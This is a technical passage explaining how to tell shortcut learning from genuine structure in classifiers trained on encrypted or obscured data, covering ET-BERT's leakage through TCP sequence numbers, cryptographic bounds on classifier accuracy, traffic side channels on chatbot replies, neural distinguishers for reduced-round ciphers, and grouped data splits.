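# Detecting shortcut learning in classifiers trained on obscured inputs

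## Shortcuts, obscured inputs and what stays visible

Shortcut learning is a model's tendency to predict a label from a cue that happens to accompany it in the collected data, without learning the property its builders wanted it to recognise. Obscured inputs are data whose content somebody has deliberately hidden or degraded, for instance by encrypting it. A classifier trained on them can score highly either by using structure in the hidden content or by using something left exposed, such as an address, a length or a timestamp. Most large-scale work on telling these apart concerns encrypted network traffic, where operators want to know which application or website produced a connection they cannot read.

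The neural network presented in *ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) shows how the confusion arises. It takes in the raw bytes of encrypted packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Given single packets from visits to 120 websites, it named the right site 97.4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for blind guessing. The researchers concluded that the encrypted data still held "implicit patterns". As a sensible precaution against the network memorising addresses, they had removed the addresses and port numbers from every packet.

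Lin and colleagues left other fields in place, including a counter that the internet's main transport protocol, TCP, writes into each packet. Every connection starts this counter at a random value and increases it as data flows, so packets from the same connection have similar numbers and packets from different connections usually do not. They then divided the packets at random, with 80% for training and the rest for validation and testing. If one packet from a twelve-packet connection lands in the test set, the chance that none of the other eleven landed in training is 0.2 to the power of 11, or about one in 49 million. A network can therefore match the test packet to training packets with similar numbers and give the same answer, without learning anything about websites.

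Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, reproduced the 97.4% accuracy, but it fell to 19.5% when they replaced the counters and timestamps with random values in the test data only. When they discarded ET-BERT's preliminary training on unlabelled traffic and started from random weights, it still reached 97.1%. Lin and colleagues had found that preliminary training mattered a great deal, but on a different dataset and with at most 100 training packets per class. When Zhao and colleagues kept all packets of a connection on the same side of the split and used a smaller, rebalanced training set, accuracy was 28.0%. Most of what looked like website recognition was recognition of connections already in the training data.

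### The verdict depends on the claim

Zhao and colleagues use a definition that goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Geirhos and colleagues reach this definition by narrowing the set of all possible rules. Only some rules fit the training data. Only some of those also work on new test data from the same source, and fewer still keep working when the data changes in ways that should not matter. A shortcut is a rule that passes the same-source test but fails after the change.

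Their toy example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. Testing on pictures with the original arrangement could not have exposed this, since location predicted the label there too. The same problem occurred in a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans, which did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

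Here, "shortcut" means the cue and not the whole rule. A shortcut predicts the label in the collected data, is not what the classifier is claimed to recognise, and need not hold elsewhere. Genuine structure is the regularity that the classifier is claimed to recognise. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026), a paper on encrypted traffic, similarly describes correlations that miss the "intended task semantics". All these definitions depend on somebody's intention. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". With stars and moons this hardly matters, because everyone agrees that a star is a shape. With encrypted traffic people do not agree, so the same cue can count as a shortcut for some and as genuine structure for others.

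Packet length is the clearest case. Encryption hides a message's content but does little to hide its size, and a video stream produces packets of different sizes from a chat. If a neural network is said to have found patterns in the ciphertext, the scrambled output of encryption, but it actually uses packet length, the claim is wrong and length is a shortcut. But length is genuine structure for traffic analysis, which predates neural classifiers and tells applications apart by the size, direction and timing of their packets.

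Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, build the traffic-analysis claim into their data format. They classify sizes, directions and timings as "behaviour", which a model may use, and addresses, server names and the name of the recording as "provenance", which they keep only for checks. They also classify the transport protocol number as provenance, because in an earlier version of their data this field was 0 in 11,985 rows, 99.9% of which belonged to one class. The zero meant that a preprocessing script had failed to read the field, and only one of their scripts produced it. A model could have scored well by detecting which script had prepared the sample.

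Whether even an address counts as a shortcut depends on what the classifier is claimed to do. Zhao and colleagues treat the removal of addresses as a design choice, since hiding them forces a model to generalise across networks, while keeping them gives a more specialised model. An operator who only wants to detect traffic to a known set of servers with fixed addresses has good reason to keep them. Somebody therefore has to write down the claim before testing starts. "Classifies encrypted traffic" is too vague, because it could describe a model that uses the ciphertext or one that uses lengths.

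### Ways of obscuring an input

Encryption is the best studied of five common ways to hide or degrade content. Each leaves something different behind.

| Method | What it does | What stays visible | A possible misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext that only a key holder can read | Length, timing, direction, headers | A site whose pages have a characteristic size |
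| Masking | Covers part of the input, such as a region of an image or a word in a sentence | Everything outside the mask, plus its position, size and outline | A mask so tight that its outline shows the object's shape |
| Scrambling | Rearranges pixels, blocks or words | The pieces themselves: colours, word counts, texture inside a block | Plenty of green in every picture of a cow |
| Filtering | Removes one component, such as the fine detail of an image or every sentence on some topic | Whatever passes the filter, such as brightness and coarse layout | A background typical of one class |
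| Packing | Compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores it at run time | The restoring routine, file size, file header | A packing tool that malware writers favour |

File names, collection dates and sample order can survive all five. "Visible metadata" means these and anything else about an obscured input that stays readable.

The methods also differ in how much they hide. Modern encryption, unlike image scrambling, has a security guarantee that specifies in advance what nobody should be able to learn. The texture inside a scrambled image's blocks may also contain real information about the object, so a high score on scrambled images is less suspicious in itself than a high score on ciphertext.

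Obscuring inputs makes shortcuts harder to catch because it removes the easiest check, looking at the data. Someone who looks through photographs of cows will eventually notice the grass behind them. Geirhos and colleagues remark that people usually have strong intuitions about what the right solution should be able to do. People have no such intuitions about ciphertext, and they don't browse it as they would photographs. An explanation like "implicit patterns" can therefore go unchallenged for years, because no reader can dispute it after a glance at the data.

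Obscuring an input also changes what a classifier can learn from it. This kind of training favors any feature that separates the classes in the data, whether or not it is relevant to the task. In a clear photograph of a cow on grass, the classifier can at least use the cow as well as the grass. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that in encrypted traffic the payload is inaccessible, so models have only side information (headers, timing, and facts about the connection as a whole). Some of this information is legitimate for traffic analysis, but some only identifies the recording. Collecting more data does not reliably help, since Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

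### Packets and connections

A packet consists of a payload, which is the data an application is sending, and a stack of headers used to deliver it. The outermost header, usually Ethernet, carries the hardware addresses of devices on the local network. The IP header comes next and carries the numerical IP addresses of the sender and receiver. The transport header, usually TCP, follows with two port numbers that identify the program on each machine. Web encryption normally covers the payload and leaves these headers unencrypted.

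A flow is all the packets in one network connection, identified by its two IP addresses, two ports and protocol. Here the term covers both directions. Some papers, including *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), use "flow" for one direction only and "session" for the pair.

TCP opens a connection with an exchange of three packets, in which each side picks a random 32-bit starting value. A packet's sequence number is then its sender's starting value plus the number of bytes already sent, and its acknowledgement number is that of the next byte the sender is due to receive. A connection that transfers 100,000 bytes in one direction covers about 0.002% of the possible sequence numbers. The two numbers together therefore place all packets of a flow close to one random point in a space of about 2^64 possible pairs, which is why Zhao and colleagues call them an implicit flow identifier.

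Many TCP packets also carry a timestamp option, which holds a 32-bit clock value from the sender and an echo of the last value received. The two machines use these values to measure the round-trip time. Packets sent within moments of each other share the leading digits of these values. Two fields in the IP header, an identification number and a checksum computed over the header, can behave similarly. An identifier field is any field that reveals which flow, device or session a sample came from, whether directly, like an IP address, or indirectly, like a sequence number.

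TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and its current version is TLS 1.3, from 2018. TLS 1.3 encrypts parts of the opening handshake that earlier versions sent in the clear, but it does not hide how much data passes or, on its own, the server name. The client's first message, the Client Hello, normally includes that name in plain text. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello encrypts the name when both the client and the server support it.

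The server name is short, but it matters because researchers often use it to label their data, as Lin and colleagues did for their 120 websites. If the name also remains in the input, the input reveals the label. Wickramasinghe and colleagues estimate that a classifier fed more than about 700 bytes from the start of a connection will generally receive the name, and classifiers in the literature commonly take 784 bytes or more. According to Zhao and colleagues, the public version of Lin and colleagues' dataset avoids the problem because it omits the opening packets.

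### The models, the datasets and the scores

Three models come up repeatedly. All are pre-trained on unlabelled traffic by reconstructing masked parts of it, then fine-tuned on a smaller labelled set. ET-BERT treats packet bytes as words and pre-trains on about 30 gigabytes of traffic, using the transformer design common in language models. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) describes YaTC as arranging the raw bytes of a flow in an image-like matrix and relating them within and across packets. *NetMamba* (2024) replaces the transformer with a state space model, a more efficient design whose computation grows only in proportion to input length, and reports accuracy above 90% on every task. Its successor, *NetMamba+* (2026), adds further kinds of traffic information to the input.

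Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. ISCXVPN2016 contains traffic from activities such as browsing, chat, email and video, with and without a virtual private network (VPN). USTC-TFC2016 contains traffic from ten harmless applications and ten pieces of malware. Lin and colleagues collected CSTNET-TLS1.3 from 120 websites between March and July 2021. Wickramasinghe and colleagues built CipherSpectrum as a modern replacement. It covers 40 web domains, with 1,000 sessions per domain for each of the three main TLS 1.3 encryption schemes, or 120,000 sessions in total.

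Researchers had long used ISCXVPN2016 and USTC-TFC2016 to evaluate classifiers of encrypted traffic, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that 98.9% of the sessions in the first and 94.7% of those in the second were not encrypted. These figures may be too high, because their script looked for protocols such as TLS and QUIC. It would have counted a session as unencrypted if the session used an encryption scheme it could not detect. Even so, a good score on either dataset is weak evidence of how well a classifier works on encrypted traffic, and both datasets were overdue for replacement.

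Results usually come as accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, or as macro-F1. For a single class, precision is the share of samples assigned to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's samples that the classifier finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On data with 90 samples of A and 10 of B, a classifier that always predicts A has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of about 47%. Zhao and colleagues complain that YaTC and NetMamba were reported with micro-F1 instead, which pools all samples before computing the score and so gives large classes more weight. When each sample has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy.

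### Available, used, needed

People who suspect a shortcut tend to conflate three questions that need different tests: whether a shortcut is available in the data, whether this model uses it, and whether the model would score as well without it.

Availability is a property of the dataset, so it can be examined without training the suspect model. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) reports that in ISCXVPN2016, 87% of flow identifiers on average occur in only one application, and 78% of all packets belong to such flows. Any feature that identifies one of these flows therefore also identifies the application, provided that the same flow appears in the training data. Wang and colleagues argue that a statistical association between a field and the label is necessary but not sufficient for a model to exploit that field. They are right that it is not sufficient, but it is necessary only when fields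 are considered one at a time. If a label depends on whether two random bits differ, neither bit alone is associated with the label, yet a model that reads both can be right every time. A field-by-field search that finds no association therefore does not prove that the data offers no shortcut.

Whether a model uses an available shortcut also depends on the model. In the stars and moons example, location was available as a cue, and a fully connected network used it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have done so, because it applies the same pattern detector at every position. Finding out whether a trained model uses a cue requires altering the cue and observing how the model responds. Zhao and colleagues did this by randomising the counters and timestamps in ET-BERT's test data.

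A model can also use a shortcut that it does not need, because another can take its place. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on header fields from the same 120 websites, again with packets split at random. With IP addresses in the input, it reached 98.9% accuracy, and pieces of those addresses ranked among its most important features. Without them, it still reached 92.6%, and they report that sequence and acknowledgement numbers became the most important features. When they removed the counters and timestamps from both the training and test data and retrained ET-BERT, it did worse but still classified 52.2% of packets correctly. They suspect that some leakage remained but do not identify the cues behind this result.

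## What a classifier can learn from encrypted data

With a sound cipher, a classifier can learn nothing from ciphertext except the length of the message. This follows almost directly from how cryptographers define security, so claims like Lin and colleagues' "implicit patterns" can be checked against theory. Several studies reviewed by Wickramasinghe and colleagues justify feeding raw encrypted traffic to machine learning models by citing the imperfect randomness of encryption algorithms. But if TLS 1.3 were imperfect enough to support scores above 90%, the ciphers that protect most of the web would be broken.

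### The indistinguishability game

An encryption scheme has three algorithms: one picks a random key, one encrypts and one decrypts. In *Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare and Rogaway want a definition of privacy under which no partial information about a message leaks, however users format their data. They argue that it is not enough to hide the key or to stop an eavesdropper from recovering the whole message. In their example, an investor sends a broker a string of bits, one per stock, with 1 for buy and 0 for sell. An eavesdropper who learns only the first bit knows whether the investor wants to buy or sell the first stock.

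The usual definition is a game between an attacker and a challenger, called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. The lecture slides *Symmetric encryption (1)* (2023) give it in six steps:

1. The challenger picks a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages it likes.
3. The challenger returns the encryption of each one under that key.
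4. The attacker submits two new messages of equal length.
5. The challenger picks one of the two at random and returns its encryption.
6. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which message the challenger picked.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. An attacker's advantage is twice its probability of winning, minus one, so it is 0 for a guesser and 1 for an attacker who always wins. In his lecture slides, Bellare calls a scheme secure if the advantage is small for all attackers that use practical amounts of computing time and encryptions. Such attackers include neural networks and attackers nobody has thought of yet.

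### From the game to a classifier

Suppose somebody trains a network to tell encrypted emails from encrypted chat messages, with all messages padded to the same length and one key used throughout. The training set consists of ciphertexts with known labels, which is what the attacker collects in steps 2 and 3. The training procedure and the resulting network together are the attacker. In step 4 the attacker submits a fresh email and a fresh chat message, and in step 6 it gives the network's answer. Its probability of winning is the network's accuracy on balanced test data, so

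advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A network with 60% accuracy would have an advantage of 0.2, which would prove the scheme insecure. If the scheme is secure and the label affects the input only through equal-length plaintexts, no efficient classifier can beat 50% accuracy by more than a negligible amount.

The attacker in the game has more control than a real classifier because it chooses the messages. Bellare also lets the attacker submit two whole streams of messages, with each message in one stream as long as its counterpart in the other, and receive the encryption of one entire stream. The game therefore covers classifiers that read a whole connection and not just a single packet. In real web traffic, each connection has its own key, so a classifier trains on data encrypted under other keys. This data gives it no advantage over the attacker, which can make up keys and encrypt as many labelled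 messages as it likes.

The argument extends to many classes. Suppose no efficient attacker can tell any two classes apart with an advantage above some small number ε. A classifier then answers "class 7" on samples of class 7 at most ε more often than it does on samples of class 1, and the same holds for every other class. Its answers on samples of class 1 must add up to 100%. With K equally common classes, adding up these inequalities and dividing by K gives

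accuracy ≤ 1/K + ε.

For 120 equally common websites, that is 0.83% plus ε. If the classes differ in size, the baseline is the share of the largest class.

ε is thought to be very small. Two of the three main TLS 1.3 encryption schemes use AES, a block cipher that encrypts 128 bits at a time. Security proofs for these schemes rest on the assumption that nobody can tell AES with a secret key from a random rearrangement of all possible blocks. This is unproven, but the best known attack on AES with a 128-bit key still needs about 2^125 encryptions. The proofs also include a bound on how much information leaks through the way a scheme uses the cipher, typically about q²/2^129 after q blocks. ET-BERT's 30 gigabytes of pre-training traffic would come to about 1.9 billion blocks. Even if all of it were encrypted with AES under a single key, the bound would be about 5 × 10^−21.

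In principle, the label is still present in the ciphertext, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every key and keep the one that produces readable text. Bellare and Rogaway note that preventing even this attack takes a key as long as all the data it encrypts, which is usually impractical. The limit is therefore on computation, and a bigger network or a larger dataset would still leave a classifier far short of the computation it needs.

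### Four premises

The argument needs the following to be true of the data:

- The key is random and does not depend on the label. IND-CPA hides messages, and a scheme can satisfy it while letting an observer tell two keys apart. Someone who encrypts each class under its own key loses the guarantee.
- Each encryption uses a fresh nonce, a value that makes two encryptions of the same message come out differently. A copied packet is not a fresh encryption, so duplicates in a dataset break this premise too.
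- Message lengths do not differ between the classes.
- Nothing readable comes attached, including headers, file names, arrival times and the order of the samples.

If a classifier scores above chance on modern ciphertext, one of these conditions has failed, unless the score is due to luck or a miscalculated chance level. The cipher could also be broken, but specialists have attacked AES for decades without finding a practical break, so this should be the last explanation to consider.

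### Length and timing

The equal-length premise fails most often, because encryption was never meant to hide length. Bellare lists the length of the message as "something we won't hide". For modern TLS, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relationship as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

where C is a small constant. An encrypted "yes" is therefore one byte longer than an encrypted "no". TLS lets the endpoints add padding to blur this, but does not require it.

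An equivalent definition of security gives a more useful benchmark than 50%. Under this definition, whatever an efficient attacker can learn about a message from the ciphertext and its length, it can learn almost as well from the length alone. A classifier that reads ciphertext should therefore do no better than one that reads only lengths. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found this when they replaced ciphertext with random bytes of the same length and accuracy hardly changed. The definition does not cover timing, because the security game does not model time.

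For some purposes, size and timing are the signals a classifier should use. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, wanted to know whether an eavesdropper could tell what someone was discussing with a chatbot. Chatbots generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. The size of each encrypted record then reflects the length of its token, and the time between records reflects how quickly the model produced each token.

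The researchers chose one target topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each of 28 chatbot models every version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated Quora questions once each. They shuffled all the queries together so that recording time could not reveal the label. They also inserted extra spaces at random, in case providers answered repeated questions from a cache. In every trial, they held out 20 of the 100 versions, with all their repeats, for testing.

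McDonald and Bar Or measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise a classifier stays as it catches more of the targets. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores the share of targets in the data, roughly half here. The best attack scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. For most models, nearly all of the attack's success came from sizes. A recurrent neural network attacking Mistral Large, for example, scored 100.0% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, was an exception, with 76.3% from sizes and 82.4% from timing.

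This is strong evidence that the encrypted traffic reveals something about the conversation, and it does not contradict the security of TLS. It is less clear whether the traffic reveals the *topic*. All the target questions are versions of one question, and most of the answers probably explain that money laundering is illegal. The classifier may have learned the traffic pattern of that answer. A harder comparison would have used questions about the legality of tax evasion or insider trading as background.

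McDonald and Bar Or's claim about surveillance is also weaker than it looks. They project that for 17 models an eavesdropper could catch 20% of target conversations with 100% precision, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic. But they had at most 11,716 background conversations per model, and finding no false alarms among that many is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, an eavesdropper who catches 20% of the targets would have a precision of only about 7%. They do warn that their figures are extrapolations and should be interpreted conservatively.

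Hiding the sizes helped only slightly. When Microsoft's service added random-length text to each token of GPT-4o mini's answers, the score of an attack that used both size and timing fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. An attacker could still observe the timing and the overall size of the response. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or had collected their data.

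### Repeated blocks and reused nonces

The nonce premise fails completely in electronic codebook (ECB) mode, the simplest way to use a block cipher. ECB cuts the message into blocks and encrypts each one separately under the same key, so equal blocks of plaintext give equal blocks of ciphertext. *Symmetric encryption*, a set of course slides from the University of California San Diego, gives an example with two encrypted votes, each Y or N. An attacker who cast the first vote can learn the second by comparing the ciphertexts, which match if the votes are the same and differ if they are not. The attack works against any scheme that always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext.

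ECB mode encrypts identical blocks identically under the same key, and a classifier can use this in two ways. If every sample has the same key, it can memorise the ciphertext of a common block, such as the opening bytes of a file format, and recognise it in other samples. If the keys differ, it can still see which blocks within a sample repeat. This is why an ECB-encrypted picture with large areas of flat colour keeps its outlines. ECB has also been used in real products, including the video-calling service Zoom.

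Better modes can also fail if someone reuses a nonce. Counter mode encrypts a series of counter values, starting from one set by the nonce, to produce a pad of random-looking bits, then flips each bit of the message wherever the pad has a 1. If every sample uses the same key and nonce, the pad is also the same, and each ciphertext is the plaintext with a fixed set of bits flipped. A fully connected network that reads bits can compensate for this exactly by changing the signs of some weights and adjusting a constant, and it will then classify the ciphertext as well as it would have classified the plaintext. A researcher who encrypts a dataset in-house and fixes the random seed to make the experiment reproducible can easily cause this by accident.

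For counter mode, it is enough that the counter values never repeat, but cipher block chaining (CBC) needs starting values that nobody can predict. In CBC, the sender combines each block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it, flipping bits as in counter mode, and combines the first block with a starting value. Suppose the starting values count up from 0. The attacker first asks for the encryption of the block 0 and receives E(0), the cipher's output on 0. It then submits the blocks 0 and 1 as its two messages. The starting value is now 1, so message 0 becomes E(1), while message 1 cancels against the starting value and becomes E(0). The attacker has already seen E(0), so it can recognize which message was encrypted and wins every time.

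### Old ciphers and missing encryption

Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that several older traffic datasets contain sessions with outdated encryption, including RC4, 3DES, and AES in CBC mode. Such data can mislead in principle, but known flaws in old ciphers are usually far too small to explain high accuracy. For example, RC4 encrypts by combining the message with a stream of supposedly random bytes, and the second byte of that stream is 0 about twice as often as it should be. If two classes always differed in that byte of the message, a classifier that exploited the flaw would gain an advantage of about 1/256, which gives an accuracy of 50.2%.

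A simpler explanation is that much of the data was never encrypted. Wickramasinghe and colleagues checked every session in the packet captures of five datasets for an encryption protocol (TLS over TCP, or DTLS or QUIC over UDP). If they found one, they read the cipher from the server's opening message. They counted sessions without one as unencrypted.

| Dataset | Content | Sessions counted as unencrypted |
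|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN2016 | Everyday activities, with and without a VPN | 98.9% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | Harmless applications and malware | 94.7% |
| ISCXTor2016 | Activities with and without the Tor anonymity network | 89.3% |
| Cross-Platform Application | Mobile apps | 69.7% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | Websites | 0% |

This count misses some kinds of encryption. It also gives a two-packet lookup of a web address, which is normally unencrypted, the same weight as an hour of encrypted video. The unencrypted share of packets, which is what matters for a classifier trained on single packets, could therefore be quite different. Still, the gap between these datasets and the modern web is very large. Wickramasinghe and colleagues cite Google's figure that by October 2024 more than 93% of the pages people loaded in Chrome came over an encrypted connection.

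A model trained on payloads from the older datasets may be learning from unencrypted data, such as host names, commands and file headers. Researchers could then report these in good faith as patterns in encrypted traffic. Wickramasinghe and colleagues think this is the likely origin of such claims. Anyone can guard against this mistake by running a similar protocol check before training. Checking whether the bytes look random is less reliable because it exposes plain text but can miss unencrypted compressed video, which looks almost as random as ciphertext.

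### When a network does find structure in ciphertext

Neural networks can find structure in ciphertext if the cipher is weak enough. The best-known case is Aron Gohr's 2019 work on Speck32/64, a small block cipher that encrypts 32 bits at a time with a 64-bit key. Speck32/64 repeats a simple scrambling operation, called a round, 22 times. Gohr trained networks on the output after only five to eight rounds.

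Gohr built on differential cryptanalysis, a standard technique in which the attacker encrypts two plaintexts that differ in a chosen way and studies how the ciphertexts differ. The difference should look random after all 22 rounds, but after only a few, some differences are still more likely than others. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) describes how Gohr turned this into a classification task. He drew a random key, made a pair of plaintexts with the chosen difference and encrypted both. The network had to distinguish such pairs from random ones. Its input was four 16-bit words, two from each ciphertext. It processed them with a convolutional layer and a stack of residual blocks, a common design in image recognition.

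Gohr's networks were about 93% accurate after five rounds and about 51% accurate after eight. They beat the classical distinguishers at every number of rounds. Classical distinguishers usually rely on the Markov assumption that the chance of each new difference depends only on the current difference, not on the underlying values. They also use only the difference between the two ciphertexts, whereas Gohr's networks received both ciphertexts in full.

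In 2021, Benamira and colleagues concluded that the network used the extra information to also detect likely differences one and two rounds before the end. They then used this idea to build a distinguisher without a neural network, and it came close to Gohr's accuracy. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) cites Bao and colleagues, who also found that networks learn more than just differences from Speck ciphertexts.

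This is genuine structure, and nobody seriously suspects a shortcut. All samples have the same length, the keys are random, and the data contains no headers or timestamps. Gohr generated both classes by computer, in whatever quantity he wanted, so he did not have to worry about recording artifacts. Accuracy declines as the number of rounds grows, as block cipher theory predicts. Others have also explained the result and reproduced most of it by hand. Claims about patterns in TLS traffic have none of this support.

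Gohr's result does not support them either. He used a cipher with most of its rounds removed, and his attacker chose pairs of related plaintexts and saw both encrypted under the same key with no nonce. Someone watching web traffic sees the output of full-strength ciphers used with nonces, and does not get such pairs.

Cryptographers have since put these networks to practical use. According to *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025), Gohr used one to attack 11 rounds of Speck, and others have combined neural networks with several other classical techniques. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* does this for integral cryptanalysis, which looks for regularities across a large set of related plaintexts. Covering more rounds usually requires varying more plaintext bits, which quickly increases the amount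 of data, so the researchers had to design more compact training data. The 2026 paper on quantization-aware training focuses instead on reducing the computing resources Gohr's network needs.

### Telling a small effect from chance

An accuracy of 51% can be a real discovery, as it was for eight-round Speck, or it can be noise. If the two classes are balanced and the n test samples are independent, a guesser's accuracy has a standard error of

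√(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

With 10,000 samples, the standard error of accuracy under random guessing is 0.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 51.5% is then three standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, and a guesser would reach it about once in 740 tries.

Traffic samples are rarely independent. Suppose the 10,000 samples are packets from 100 flows, with 100 near-identical packets in each. A classifier will get almost all of a flow's packets right or almost all of them wrong, so the test has only about 100 independent samples. The standard error rises to about 5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 51.5% is only 0.3 standard errors above chance. A classifier that guessed each flow's label at random would do at least that well nearly four times in ten.

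Real packets fall somewhere between identical and independent. If each flow contributes m packets, and ρ is the correlation between getting one packet right and getting another from the same flow right, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With ρ = 1 this gives the 100 coin flips. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 packets to about 917, which puts an accuracy of 51.5% less than one standard error above chance. An evaluator who doesn't want to estimate ρ can shuffle the labels among whole flows, train and test again, and repeat a few hundred times. The share of shuffled runs that match or beat the real score estimates how often chance alone would produce a score at least that high. This takes a lot of compute for large networks. Repeatedly drawing whole flows at random from the test set and measuring how much the accuracy varies takes less.

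None of this proves that the data contains no signal. If a classifier gets 50.0% on 10,000 independent samples, its true accuracy is probably below 51%, but a better classifier might do well on the same data.

### Leakage assessment in hardware

Engineers who test cryptographic chips face almost the same problem. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, and an attacker who measures it may be able to work out the key. In *DL-LA*, Moos, Wegener and Moradi (2019) use a neural network to look for such leaks. They feed the chip one of two fixed inputs at a time, record a trace of measurements for each run, and train the network to identify which input the chip was processing. Then they test the network on new traces. If it does better than guessing, the traces depend on the input.

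Their test for "better than guessing" is exact. Under pure guessing, the number of correct answers among M balanced test traces follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of at least s correct answers is

0.5^M × [C(M, s) + C(M, s + 1) + … + C(M, M)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of M. They report a leak only if this probability is at most 1 in 100,000. At 75% accuracy, 76 test traces are enough to clear this bar. At 51% it takes 45,600, and at 50.1% about 4.5 million. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 18 divided by the square of the advantage, so halving the advantage quadruples the traces. Eight-round Speck, at about 51.4%, would need roughly 23,000 pairs, which a computer can generate in moments.

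Moos and colleagues also separate the sizes of the training and test sets, which people tend to add together. The training set size represents how much data an attacker would need, while the test set size only determines how sure the evaluator can be. If a network trained on 1,000 traces needs 100 million test traces to reach the required confidence, the evaluator can still conclude that 1,000 traces leak some information.

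The older method, Welch's t-test, compares the average measurement of the two groups at each moment separately, so it misses leaks that show up only in a combination of moments. Each comparison is also another chance for a false alarm. With 2,000 independent moments and a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2%. The network produces a single result for the whole set of traces, so there is only one chance for a false alarm. That benefit disappears if somebody trains twenty networks and reports the best, unless they tighten the threshold or test the best network on fresh data.

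In nine case studies on three kinds of hardware, all running a small cipher called PRESENT, the networks either needed fewer traces than the classical tests or gave more confident results. In one case, both classical tests failed, while the network succeeded with half the traces. Moos and colleagues do not claim that their method misses fewer leaks in general, and a detected leak does not mean that an attacker can recover the key.

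Engineers testing a chip for leaks record traces for the two inputs in random order. The method depends on this because chips warm up and measuring equipment drifts. If an engineer recorded all the traces for one input in the morning and all those for the other in the afternoon, the network could tell them apart by temperature, even on a chip that leaks nothing. The binomial test would then indicate a leak with very high confidence. A traffic dataset recorded one application at a time has the same flaw. No significance test can correct for it, because the difference between the recordings is real and more data only makes it easier to detect.

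## Splitting data so that identifiers cannot carry the label

An evaluator who suspects that a classifier recognises recordings rather than content can use a grouped split, which puts all samples from one source, such as a flow, a device or a capture file, in either the training set or the test set. The classifier can still learn an identifier peculiar to one source, but that identifier will not help it classify test data from other sources. The evaluator does not need to know which field contains the identifier.

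### A lookup table that recognises flows

Suppose somebody records 200 flows of ten packets each and labels every flow "chat" or "video" by tossing a coin. The labels mean nothing, so an honest test should give an accuracy of 50%. Each flow's sequence numbers start at a random point between 0 and about 4.29 billion and rise by 1,000 with every packet. The classifier is a table that stores the sequence number and label of every training packet. For each test packet, it finds the closest stored number and copies the label. Part of the table might look like this:

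| Stored sequence number | Flow | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 814,203,000 | A | chat |
| 814,205,000 | A | chat |
| 2,377,640,000 | B | video |
| 2,377,641,000 | B | video |
| 3,901,118,000 | C | chat |

Under a random split of packets, the missing packet 814,204,000 might land in the test set. Both of its nearest neighbours come from flow A, so the table correctly returns "chat". With 80% of packets in the training set, nearly every test packet has close neighbours there from its own flow. The table can be wrong when another flow happens to start nearby, but this affects at most about one packet in 800, and half of those neighbours have the right label anyway. The table is therefore more than 99.9% accurate, even though the labels were assigned by coin flip.

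Under a grouped split, every test packet comes from a flow that is not in the table. A packet numbered 2,900,012,000 gets the label of flow B, which is half a billion away and whose label was set by a separate coin toss, so accuracy drops to 50%.

A neural network can do much the same without calculating distances. A sequence number has four bytes, and in a flow that carries less than 65,536 bytes the upper two change at most once. Wang and colleagues identify these constant leading bits as a potential shortcut. ET-BERT reads packets in two-byte units, so it receives the upper half of a sequence number as a single unit. It only needs to memorise which of these units occurred with which website. When two websites share a unit, the upper half of the acknowledgement number usually distinguishes them.

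Splitting by flow removes cues that identify a flow, but it can leave cues that identify a recording session. Gont and Bellovin (2012) recall in *Defending against Sequence Number Attacks* that the original TCP standard suggested taking the initial sequence numbers of all connections from one counter, which would go up by 1 roughly every 4 microseconds. Such a counter repeats only every 4.8 hours, so its value reveals roughly when a connection opened. Two flows from the same minute would have similar starting numbers, and a per-flow split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Modern systems avoid this by adding a secret offset for each connection, but timestamps can have the same weakness on a machine that uses one clock for all its connections.

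### Six models on 120 websites

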